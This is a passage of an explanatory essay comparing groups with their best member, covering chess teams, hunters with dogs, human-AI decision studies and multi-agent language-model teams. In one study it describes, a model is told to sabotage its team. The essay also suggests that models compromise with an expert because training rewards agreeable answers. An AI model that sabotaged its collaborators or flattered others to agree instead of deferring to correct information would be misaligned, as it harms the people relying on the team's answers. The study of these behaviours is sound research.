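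Even if *c* exists, it doesn't show whether groups outthink their best member, because it compares groups only with other groups. The same factor could have appeared in Woolley's experiments even if every group had done worse than its best member would have done alone. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, treats research on *c* and research on synergy as separate traditions.

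### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. The game lasted four months, whereas small groups in a laboratory have only a few hours. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on the team's moves, and each side had a day for each move. Four strong young players published recommendations, voters argued about them on a public forum, and the team played the move with the most votes.

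Shared analysis guided the voters. One of their four advisers was 15-year-old Irina Krush, who had won the US women's championship the year before. She gathered analysis from the forum and from stronger players and organized it into a tree of possible continuations. Voters usually followed her advice. On the tenth move they adopted a new idea of hers that surprised Kasparov and led to a very complicated game. On the 58th, her recommendation appeared late and they chose a weaker move. Kasparov won four moves later and said that no other game had taken him so much effort.

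Most of those voters would have lost quickly on their own, so the World Team was far better than its average member. It may also have been better than its best active member, because it gave a world champion so much trouble. But Krush never played Kasparov alone with a day for each move, which would have tested this. The voters also had chess programs, and Kasparov later admitted to reading their forum.

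Condorcet's theorem implies that the 50,000 voters would have been almost unbeatable if each had been even slightly more likely to choose the best move than any other, and if their mistakes had been independent. But they read the same recommendations and had the same blind spots. It is also hard to show others that a chess move is good, since its value may become clear only many moves later. The group's organisation mattered more than its size. A few people did most of the analysis, and when their advice failed to arrive, the other voters could not replace it.

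### What organisations can do that people can't

The evidence that groups can outperform their best member is much stronger from science and industry than from any experiment. No single person could build a modern airliner or run a large hospital. If intelligence is defined as the ability to reach many kinds of goal, some organisations are therefore more intelligent than any individual. But organisations also have far more labour, knowledge and time than an individual, and forecasters need to know how much of their advantage would remain without these extra resources.

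Part of a group's advantage is just extra labour. AI Impacts points out that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, but this doesn't make any of them better at therapy. Specialisation also lets a hospital treat many more illnesses than any of its doctors could alone, because each doctor has spent years learning a different field. Together the doctors know more than any one of them, but a patient with a heart problem still gets treatment from people with human-level knowledge of hearts.

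We can separate these advantages from better thinking by imagining one healthy engineer who never ages, has a perfect library and can work as long as necessary. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak. If each worked on it for five years, they did 2 million years of work in total. The immortal engineer could perhaps learn each specialty in turn and eventually finish designing the rocket, though launching it would take a crew. If so, the programme's advantage over one engineer was speed and stored knowledge.

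Mathematics gives a cleaner example because it doesn't depend on physical strength. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in several hundred papers totaling more than 10,000 pages, and filled the last known gap in 2004. None of them could have written the whole proof in a lifetime, but a mathematician could work out each page, and later ones could build on it without repeating the work. Writing the results down let the group carry out a chain of reasoning far longer than any member could.

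Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues that this kind of organisation broadens intelligence more easily than it deepens it. A company can collect ideas from all its employees and pick the best, but it may be unable to produce an idea that none of them could have had alone. It can also use only the ideas that its decision-makers recognise as good. More staff won't make it react faster than a person either. Ten people can add up a long list of numbers much sooner than one, but they can't speed up a calculation in which every step depends on the one before.

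This limit holds for ideas that one person must think of whole. It is weaker for ideas that people can build in parts, such as the classification, or the puzzle solutions that two of Shaw's students could reach only together. No member has to think of the entire solution, but the group must be able to produce each part and recognise that the parts fit. Groups of people can do this for far more problems than groups of dogs can.

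A commenter on the AI Impacts page gives another reason not to call companies superintelligent. A chess grandmaster can't find better moves than a strong chess program, so when the program makes a strange move, the grandmaster should assume the move is good. Nobody trusts companies that way. Outsiders often spot a company's mistakes years before it corrects them, and its share price may jump when it fires its chief executive. The page's author replies that efficiency is relative, since a company can be inefficient compared with a whole market and still outperform the people trying to control it.

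Both are right about different comparisons. A company can easily outperform a person at building aircraft and still have a strategy that a single outsider can see is foolish. Its engineers can test a wing to show that it works, but its managers can't test a ten-year strategy before they choose it. Organisations are therefore most clearly superhuman at work that people can divide, check and write down. When a decision depends on one person's judgement, even a large organisation may do no better than the person who makes it, and if it has put the wrong person in charge, it can do worse than its best member would.

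## What does a weaker partner add to a stronger one?

A hunter with a dog is a real case of a human-level mind working with a dog-level one. Records of actual hunts show that the dog matters much more than adding up their cortical neurons would suggest. The dog has only about 3.5% as many as the person.

### Hunting with dogs

*Interspecific cooperation in human (Homo sapiens) hunting* (Ruusila and Pesonen, 2004) analysed 5,250 cards on which Finnish groups had recorded their moose hunts in autumn 2001. In groups of fewer than ten, hunters with a dog obtained 13.1 kilograms of moose per person per day, 56% more than the 8.4 kilograms obtained by hunters without one. Larger groups also did better with dogs, but the difference was smaller.

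Without a dog, some of the hunters have to drive the moose toward the others. A good dog can stop a moose and hold it in place by barking while one hunter gets close enough to shoot. Dogs made the most difference in districts where moose were scarce, which suggests they help mainly by finding the animal. In the smallest groups, extra dogs brought no further gain, probably because there were too few hunters to follow them. But the groups chose whether to use a dog, so those with dogs may also have been keener or more skilful.

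For *Hunting with Dogs in Nicaragua*, Koster (2008) went out with Mayangna and Miskito hunters in a tropical forest and recorded which animals they came across. Hunts without dogs were rare, so the figures in the last column are rough.

| Animal | Encounters per 100 hours with dogs | Without dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Agouti (a small rodent) | 35 | 4 |
| Paca (a larger rodent) | 18 | 0 |
| Armadillo | 5 | 1 |
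| Collared peccary (a wild pig) | 2 | 2 |
| Red brocket deer | 1 | 1 |

With dogs, hunters encountered more agoutis, pacas and armadillos, but the number of encounters with peccaries and deer hardly changed. Pacas and armadillos are active at night, and dogs can trace them to their burrows by scent. This pattern suggests that dogs did not make people better hunters in general.

The dogs also took up the hunters' time. An agouti that dogs have chased into a hole takes about 28 minutes to dig out and prepare, whereas hunters with guns in Bolivia needed about 6 minutes per agouti. Overall, hunters with only dogs brought home 1.04 kilograms of meat per hour, hunters with only rifles 1.33, and hunters with both 2.39. Nearly all the advantage of having both came from tapirs, which can weigh 300 kilograms. Dogs found six of the eight tapirs that hunters killed on day trips. Without the trips on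 which hunters killed a tapir, those with both did no better than those with rifles alone. This is weak evidence, because it depends on a few very large animals and the overall differences were not statistically significant. Still, the tapirs show how the combination works. Dogs can rarely help kill a tapir, but they can find one for a person with a rifle, who can kill it but would seldom find it alone.

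When the only task is to find something, a dog may be a stronger partner than a person. Smallwood and colleagues (2020) compared dogs and people searching the same plots for bats killed by wind turbines. The dogs found 71 bats in 55 searches and the people found one in 69 searches, so the dogs found about 90 times as many per search. A person still has to choose the plots and estimate from the count how many bats the turbines are killing.

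### Chess teams of people and engines

In chess, people have been both the stronger and the weaker partner. When engines (chess-playing programs) were weak, strong players used them to check their calculations. By 2005 the best engines were stronger than any person, and organisers began holding "freestyle" tournaments in which players could use any help they liked. People called a team of human and engine a "centaur".

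Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first of these tournaments, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They were rated 1685 and 1398, used three ordinary computers, and beat teams that included grandmasters rated up to 1,000 points higher. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about 0.3% of the available points.

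The amateurs' skill evidently lay in using the engines. Krakowski and colleagues compared the same people's results in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments, and found that the ability to work with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess ability. According to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*, people could save the engine time by ruling out moves, and could compare different programs' recommendations.

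Centaurs, teams of people and chess engines, consistently won the eight freestyle tournaments held from 2005 to 2008. How much the people contributed is less certain. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger, later engine to judge centaurs' performances from those years and about as many by engines alone. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's moves, 85 were by centaurs. But centaurs did slightly worse than engines when judged by how much a player's errors weakened their position on average.

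Business Insider cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought that a person with an engine was generally better than an engine alone in 2008 but that this was becoming less true. The later history of correspondence chess, in which players may use engines and think for days about each move, supports him. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning a game in 2017 with a move that engines had overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece. Edwards went on to win the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other was against a player who seems to have abandoned nearly all his games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that, leaving such cases aside, the other 120 games of the final produced only one ordinary win.

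The large number of draws doesn't prove that the players contributed nothing. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a very helpful person can't win against it. But the players had strong reasons to look for improvements, and one of them spent thousands of hours on a single game without winning it. Whatever people still added had almost no effect on the results.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) directly tested the effect of a growing gap in strength. It paired Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the "manager", chose between them. The first version of Leela tested was about as strong as Maia. Playing alone against another engine, Maia scored 40% of the points and Leela 35%. The team scored between the two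 when the manager chose at random. It scored 54%, showing strong synergy, when the manager had learned from the results of earlier games which partner to trust in which positions.

The manager's own chess ability mattered little. A strong engine that would have scored 94% by itself scored only about 50% when it managed Maia and Leela. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it chose moves that were good for a player of its own strength, even though Maia or Leela would have to continue the game.

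They then replaced Leela with stronger versions and left Maia unchanged. Both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone when the gap was modest, but neither did when it was larger. A manager that could see how the game would actually go, including the opponent's replies, still gained from Maia's occasional good moves, but no real team has such a manager. Maia could therefore still help in a few positions, but the other managers couldn't identify them.

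*Gwern about centaurs*, a LessWrong discussion, concerns the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful pairing of person and machine (a "centaur") will last more than ten years before the person becomes a liability. One reader objected that chess is a poor guide to most human work because it has limited options and no hidden information. Gwern answered that people had been happy to generalise from chess when centaurs were winning. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't make chess a better guide, and experiments on other tasks are more informative.

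### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the combination's average score would be at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

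Martech Zone, a marketing site, mistakenly describes this finding as "worse outcomes than either working alone". A team can do better than the weaker partner and still do worse than the stronger one. The average shows a lack of strong synergy, but not whether the AI helped people who would otherwise have worked alone.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. Human-AI combinations often fell short in decision-making but showed promise in creative work, according to a press release from MIT Sloan (2024). This is probably because two partners can each write part of a text but have to settle on one answer to a question. A later MIT Sloan article reports that combinations also tended to gain when people were already better than the AI.

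When an AI is better at a task than a person, its decisions tend to get worse if the person makes the final decision. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Overruling a random tenth of its answers would reduce accuracy from 73% to about 68%.

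The experiments ended before the current generation of AI. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so the results for a stronger AI partner are now more relevant, but an average from 2023 may no longer hold.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and AI made systematically different mistakes. Adding an AI model to a group of people helped, and so did adding people to a group of AI models. Condorcet's jurors lose this benefit when they all see the same misleading evidence. The benefit of mixing people and AI will shrink if AI models stop making the mistakes that doctors can correct.

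### Four language models and an expert

AI systems can also make poor use of their strongest partner. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) formed teams of four language models. Each model first answered alone. The four then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Afterwards each model gave a final answer, and the majority vote set the team's answer.

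Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In the first, a team that has crash-landed on the Moon ranks 15 items by how much they would help it survive. The second is a similar task set at sea, and in the third the team ranks four candidates for student president. The error is the number of places each item is from its correct position, added up over all the items. Pappu and colleagues used small models for these tasks and gave one of the models the expert's information.

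| Average error | Expert alone | Team that must find its expert | Team that knows its expert | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The teams always did much worse than their expert. In some teams, the instructions named the expert and told the other members to start from its complete ranking. This helped with the student president task but made almost no difference on the survival tasks, so the teams' main difficulty was using the expert's knowledge. Discussion itself did no harm, since four experts together did about as well as one. Earlier studies cited by Pappu and colleagues found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

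The transcripts show that teams went wrong by compromising with their expert instead of deferring. In one, the expert explained why a portable heater should stay low on the list, and another model called these points valid but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and student-president tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.69, and teams that deferred more did better. The pattern on the sea task was similar but too weak to be statistically reliable.

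Averaging can cancel opposite errors, but it does harm when one member already has the right answer. Suppose the expert puts an item in the right place and everyone else puts it eight places too high. The average will be four places too high for a pair, six for a team of four, and seven for a team of eight. Pappu and colleagues tried these three sizes and found that larger teams fell further behind their expert on all three tasks, even when they knew who the expert was.

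Stronger instructions helped. On the Moon task, a computer search for better wording reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6 when working alone. But the wording it found told the models to copy the expert exactly, which leaves little reason to have a team.

One advantage of compromise is that it can limit the harm a bad member does. When Pappu and colleagues gave one model the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the others diluted its influence and the results hardly suffered. The models' readiness to compromise may come from training that rewards agreeable answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

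Pappu and colleagues also gave stronger teams 100 questions from each of five AI benchmarks. These teams combined models of different ability, such as GPT-5 with three weaker ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Majority vote without discussion | Team that must find its expert | Team that knows its expert | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
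| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 73 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 14 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's best-known result is that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. This compares the fourth column with the last, where the "best member" can be a different model for every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team score of 28 is 41% below 47.5. To reach 47.5, a team would have to identify the right member to follow on every question. Compared with the best single model, the teams were 0.5 to 2 points behind on four benchmarks, a difference of a question or two. They were clearly worse only in mathematics, by 10.5 points.

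Teams that were told which member was the expert on each question beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers chose the experts using the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice. These results show that the weaker models could answer some questions that the strongest one couldn't, and that the teams could use some of those answers when told which model was the expert.

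Weak partners can do a lot of harm when a team votes without discussion. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% alone and its three partners scored 12.5% to 15%. With one vote each, the team scored 14%. Discussion doubled this to 28%, presumably because GPT-5 could often persuade the others, but the team still did no better than GPT-5 alone. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may defer to an expert more readily.

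### When should the weaker partner decide?

For a series of separate decisions, a simple formula gives the value of letting the weaker partner make some of them:

change in accuracy = *f* × (*w* − *s*)

Here *f* is the share of cases the weaker partner decides, and *w* and *s* are the weaker and stronger partners' chances of being right in those cases. Suppose an AI gets 95% of all diagnoses right and a doctor gets 75%. But in the tenth of cases that involve some unusual symptom, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI only 60%. If the doctor decides those cases, the team's accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, to 97%. If the doctor instead decides a random tenth of cases, accuracy falls by 2 points, and if the doctor decides every case, it falls by 20.

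The formula doesn't include the partners' general ability. A dog can be far less intelligent than a hunter and still be the right one to choose which scent to follow. But as the stronger partner improves at everything, *s* rises, and the weaker one should decide fewer cases. Those cases also become harder to identify, as happened with Maia and the stronger versions of Leela.

If nobody can identify such cases in advance, several weaker partners may still provide useful evidence when they agree. If votes are weighted by log-odds, the AI in the example gets 1.28 and each doctor gets 0.48. On a yes-or-no question, two doctors who disagree with the AI should not overrule it, because their combined weight is only 0.96. Three should, with a combined weight of 1.44, provided that the doctors' errors are independent of one another and of the AI's.

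A weaker partner with no special ability can still save the stronger partner time. If a third of an expert's work is routine and an assistant can do it reliably, the expert can do 50% more of the difficult work. If checking the assistant takes half as long as doing the routine work, the gain falls to 20%. In either case the team gets more done but can't solve harder problems than the expert could alone. The assistant must also be cheap. Koster found that nobody in the Nicaraguan villages had paid more than about $24 for a dog, while even a second-hand rifle could cost more than $150. When tapirs are left out of the count, hunters with only dogs obtained 87% as much meat per hour as hunters with only rifles.

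Each partner should also have authority only over the part it does better, and even dogs and hunters don't manage this perfectly. The hunters decide whether to dig out a burrow, but the dog chooses what to chase, and they have no command to call it off. When it chases a deer, which hunters without guns can almost never catch, the hunters lose nearly 40 minutes on average waiting for it to come back.

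## When do teams of AI agents outperform a single agent?

An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as web search and reacting to the results. A developer with one good agent can start a thousand copies in minutes. A team of agents may do better than one because it does more computation in total. It can also process more text, because each agent has its own context, the text that a model can take into account at one time. We can attribute the team's advantage to a better division of labour only if it still does better when a single agent has the same computation and the same text.

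### Many attempts by one model

The simplest team is a set of copies of one model that don't communicate. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models try the same problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per problem by the DeepSeek model also solved more than one attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o at a lower total cost (29.6% for $10.80, compared with 24% for $39).

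For several models, coverage rose almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points. Models from the same family had curves of the same shape, shifted sideways. Because the axis is logarithmic, this shift means that switching to a stronger model in the family had about the same effect as multiplying the weaker model's attempts by a fixed number. This gives a rough estimate of how many more agents would match a better one, but only for problems that the weaker model sometimes solves. On a set of programming-contest problems, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

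In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed some of these data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was right in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts each. The true figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

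A problem counts toward coverage if any attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which one. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at the mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then picked one answer to each problem, either by majority vote or by having another model score the answers. The better method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 attempts, the model produced a right answer to nearly every problem, but the system chose a wrong one more than half the time.

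Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why adding votes eventually stops raising accuracy. With more attempts, the model's most common answer to a problem becomes more certain to win the vote, even if it is wrong. Accuracy therefore settles at the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, usually within a few dozen attempts. To do better, the system needs information from outside the sampled answers. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) lists running a program, testing it and checking a proof as possible sources.

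Most checkers make mistakes too. Suppose the system picks at random among the answers that a checker accepts. For a single problem, Iyengar derives the formula

chance of handing in a right answer = (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*)

where *a* is the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, and *n* is the number of attempts. As *n* grows, the second bracket approaches 1, and the result approaches *a* / *s*, the share of accepted answers that are right. The table applies this to a problem that the model solves in 1% of its attempts. Both checkers accept every right answer.

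| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 17% |

With the same imperfect checker, a model that solves the problem in 10% of its attempts would reach 69%. Weak agents therefore need a more accurate checker than strong ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that on programming tasks with incomplete tests, a weak model cannot match one attempt by a sufficiently strong model, however many attempts it makes. If submitting a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

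Better models make some mistakes that are harder to catch. On one set of programming tasks, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the standard tests, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Adding more checkers may not help. Iyengar examined eight language models judging mathematical answers and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of just one made almost no difference on the mathematical answers. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, taking the majority raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

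### Different models or copies of the best one?

If copies of a model repeat one another's mistakes, a team of different models might do better. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a system in which six models propose answers and another model combines them into one. It reports that several different models consistently gave better results than one model used repeatedly.

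Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, but took all six answers from the strongest of the six models. A language model compared the results with reference answers and judged the mixed team's better 59.1% of the time and the team of copies' better 65.7% of the time. The strongest model scored 53.1% alone, and the weakest 25.4%. The mixed team had more variety, but its weaker members' answers lowered its score more than the variety raised it.

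*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. It used 113 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025 to test 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best average combined two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third-best forecaster alone, but leaving it out lowered the score most because its forecasts resembled the others' least. The drop was only 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

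Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, chose the best team using the same questions that they scored it on, which inflates the team's score. They also allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so they never tested five forecasts from the best one. Still, the two results are compatible, because the forecasters' individual scores were within a few points of one another, whereas the strongest model in the other experiment scored twice as high as the weakest. When a team averages its answers, a weak member helps only if the variety it adds outweighs its extra error.

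Different models also fail on many of the same problems. On the mathematics problems, mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B raised coverage by 1.6 percentage points. If their mistakes had been independent, the gain would have been about 5 points. Iyengar's data cover 175 systems that attempted the same 500 software problems, 26 of which no system solved.

### Five ways to organise agents

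Copies that only answer questions can't divide up a job. For *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave agents longer tasks that required tools and many steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of them on two more. Each model worked in five arrangements, which makes 260 configurations:

- single: one agent does the whole task
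- independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their results without comparing them
- centralised: a coordinator hands out work to three agents, then checks and combines their results
- decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree
- hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, which can also talk to one another

The table gives average success rates. Those marked "about" are calculated from rounded percentage changes.

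| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
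| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The largest relative gain over a single agent is 80.8% (28 percentage points), in financial analysis, and the largest relative loss is 70.0% (40 points), in the video game Minecraft.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent could read news about regulation while a second studied a company's filings and a third looked at its operations. None had to wait for the others, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another did the crafting, and a third checked an inventory that all of them could already see. The extra agents used computation on messages that didn't help build the wall.

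Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same amount of computation, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. Their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take at most 10 turns, while a coordinator's three agents could take up to 45 in total. On average, single agents took 7.2 turns and centralised teams took 27.7. The two had almost the same overall success rate, but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from more searching. Extra turns alone can't have been enough, though, because the teams also had them in Minecraft and did much worse than single agents.

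### Is there a ceiling at 45%?

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a task's problems. They derived this figure from a formula fitted to all 260 results. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the formula multiplies the logarithm of the team's size by

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression is zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Below that, more agents raise the predicted performance, and above it they lower it. This makes sense, because a successful agent leaves few mistakes for a team to correct, while the cost of coordination remains. For software repair and command-line tasks, the rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

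The exact ceiling is unreliable. The 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the ceiling a long way. The 0.236 is no longer statistically significant after a correction for all the results coming from only six benchmarks (*p* = 0.105). The term that survives this correction is the single agent's score on its own, which implies only that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well. Kim and colleagues still call the ceiling their most robust finding. The 16 combinations also used just 20 problems each, and an agent that was lucky on those 20 would look both strong and hard for a team to beat. In office work, debating teams did slightly better than single agents that already scored 62.9%.

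In Kim and colleagues' study, single agents failed 53.4% of the time. Independent teams, which had no checker, failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often, and centralised teams, whose coordinator checked the work, failed 53.7% of the time, or 1.01 times as often. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra effort coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams didn't vote, so their poor results are no evidence against voting.

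The full formula has an R-squared of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in the results that Kim and colleagues held back when fitting it. A much simpler formula, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full formula identified the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back configurations. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three, and another arrangement did better in each case.

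### The same budget for one agent and a team

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on reasoning. The questions required combining several facts. In the debating team, two agents answered separately and criticised each other's answers, and a final call to the model chose one. In another team, the agents answered separately and a judge picked the best answer. A third team split the question into steps and passed the results along. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for four models on two sets of questions.

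| Limit on reasoning | Single agent | Debate | Separate answers and a judge | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 36.4 |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 | 37.9 |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 38.7 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams had room for useful reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent did best on average, and with 10,000 it roughly tied with two of the teams. The comparison may have favored the teams, because under the same limit the step-by-step team using Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent.

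Debate did better than separate answers and a judge when the token budget was small, but the advantage disappeared at 10,000 tokens. A judge's choice differs from a majority vote, though, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study by Smit and colleagues in which debate did not reliably beat asking one model several times and taking its most common answer. This is unsurprising, because copies with the same knowledge can add little to one another's answers. Discussion has more to offer when members are unequal, as in the teams where GPT-5 could persuade three weaker models that would otherwise have outvoted it.

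Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to favour a single agent. A message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the text the sender had read. An agent that made perfect use of the full text could therefore do at least as well as one that received only messages about it. Real models use long or confusing text imperfectly, so Tran and Kiela tested both approaches on degraded text. The single agent was still ahead of the step-by-step team when 30% of the text was replaced with random words, but the team was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced the single agent's lead but did not reverse it.

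Dividing up the reading can also save money. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) used 102 questions that each required information from a whole set of financial reports or research papers, totalling 200,000 to 250,000 tokens. It assigned a cheap agent to each document and had a stronger model combine the findings. This team scored 58.1 out of 100, while a single agent that searched all the documents for relevant passages scored 32.8. One model that received the full text scored higher, at 68.0, but the team cost 38% as much. The team's advantage over the single searching agent matters more when a collection is too large for any model's context.

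### Larger teams and newer models

Kim and colleagues also tried teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. If the total budget is fixed, each agent in a large team has little left for its own work.

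Developers who don't fix the budget can run much larger teams. Akay and colleagues cite MegaAgent, in which up to 590 agents cooperated by splitting a task at several levels. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic attributes much of the advantage of such systems to the extra computation. Multi-agent systems can still be worth the money when an answer is valuable, or when it is urgent, since agents working in parallel finish sooner. But a single agent with 590 times the usual budget and a good way of keeping notes might be able to do the same job as 590 agents.

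The million-step Towers of Hanoi run comes closer to something a single agent could not do, since models that wrote out every move themselves failed on much shorter puzzles. But those models used far less computation than the million-step run, and one agent could in principle have made the same calls one after another. The run succeeded because its steps were short and checked, not because it used many agents.

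Nearly all of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Kim and colleagues did repeat the web-research test with three models newer than those in their main experiment:

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The model that did best alone gained least from a team, which fits the idea of a ceiling. Independent teams of either Gemini model did slightly better than a single agent, though in the main experiment such teams had done much worse at web research. With about 100 tasks per score, a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Tran and Kiela compared successive versions of Gemini without a limit on reasoning. Both the single agent and the step-by-step team improved with each version, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

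These models too are now well behind the best available. A stronger model will score above 45% on many of the tasks in these experiments, leaving a team less to add. Its developers will then give it harder tasks, and it will again fail more often than it succeeds. Whether a team helps with those tasks will depend on whether the work can be split up, as financial analysis can, or must be done one step at a time, and on whether anyone can recognise a right answer.

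## How fast would machines pass from dog level through the human range and beyond?

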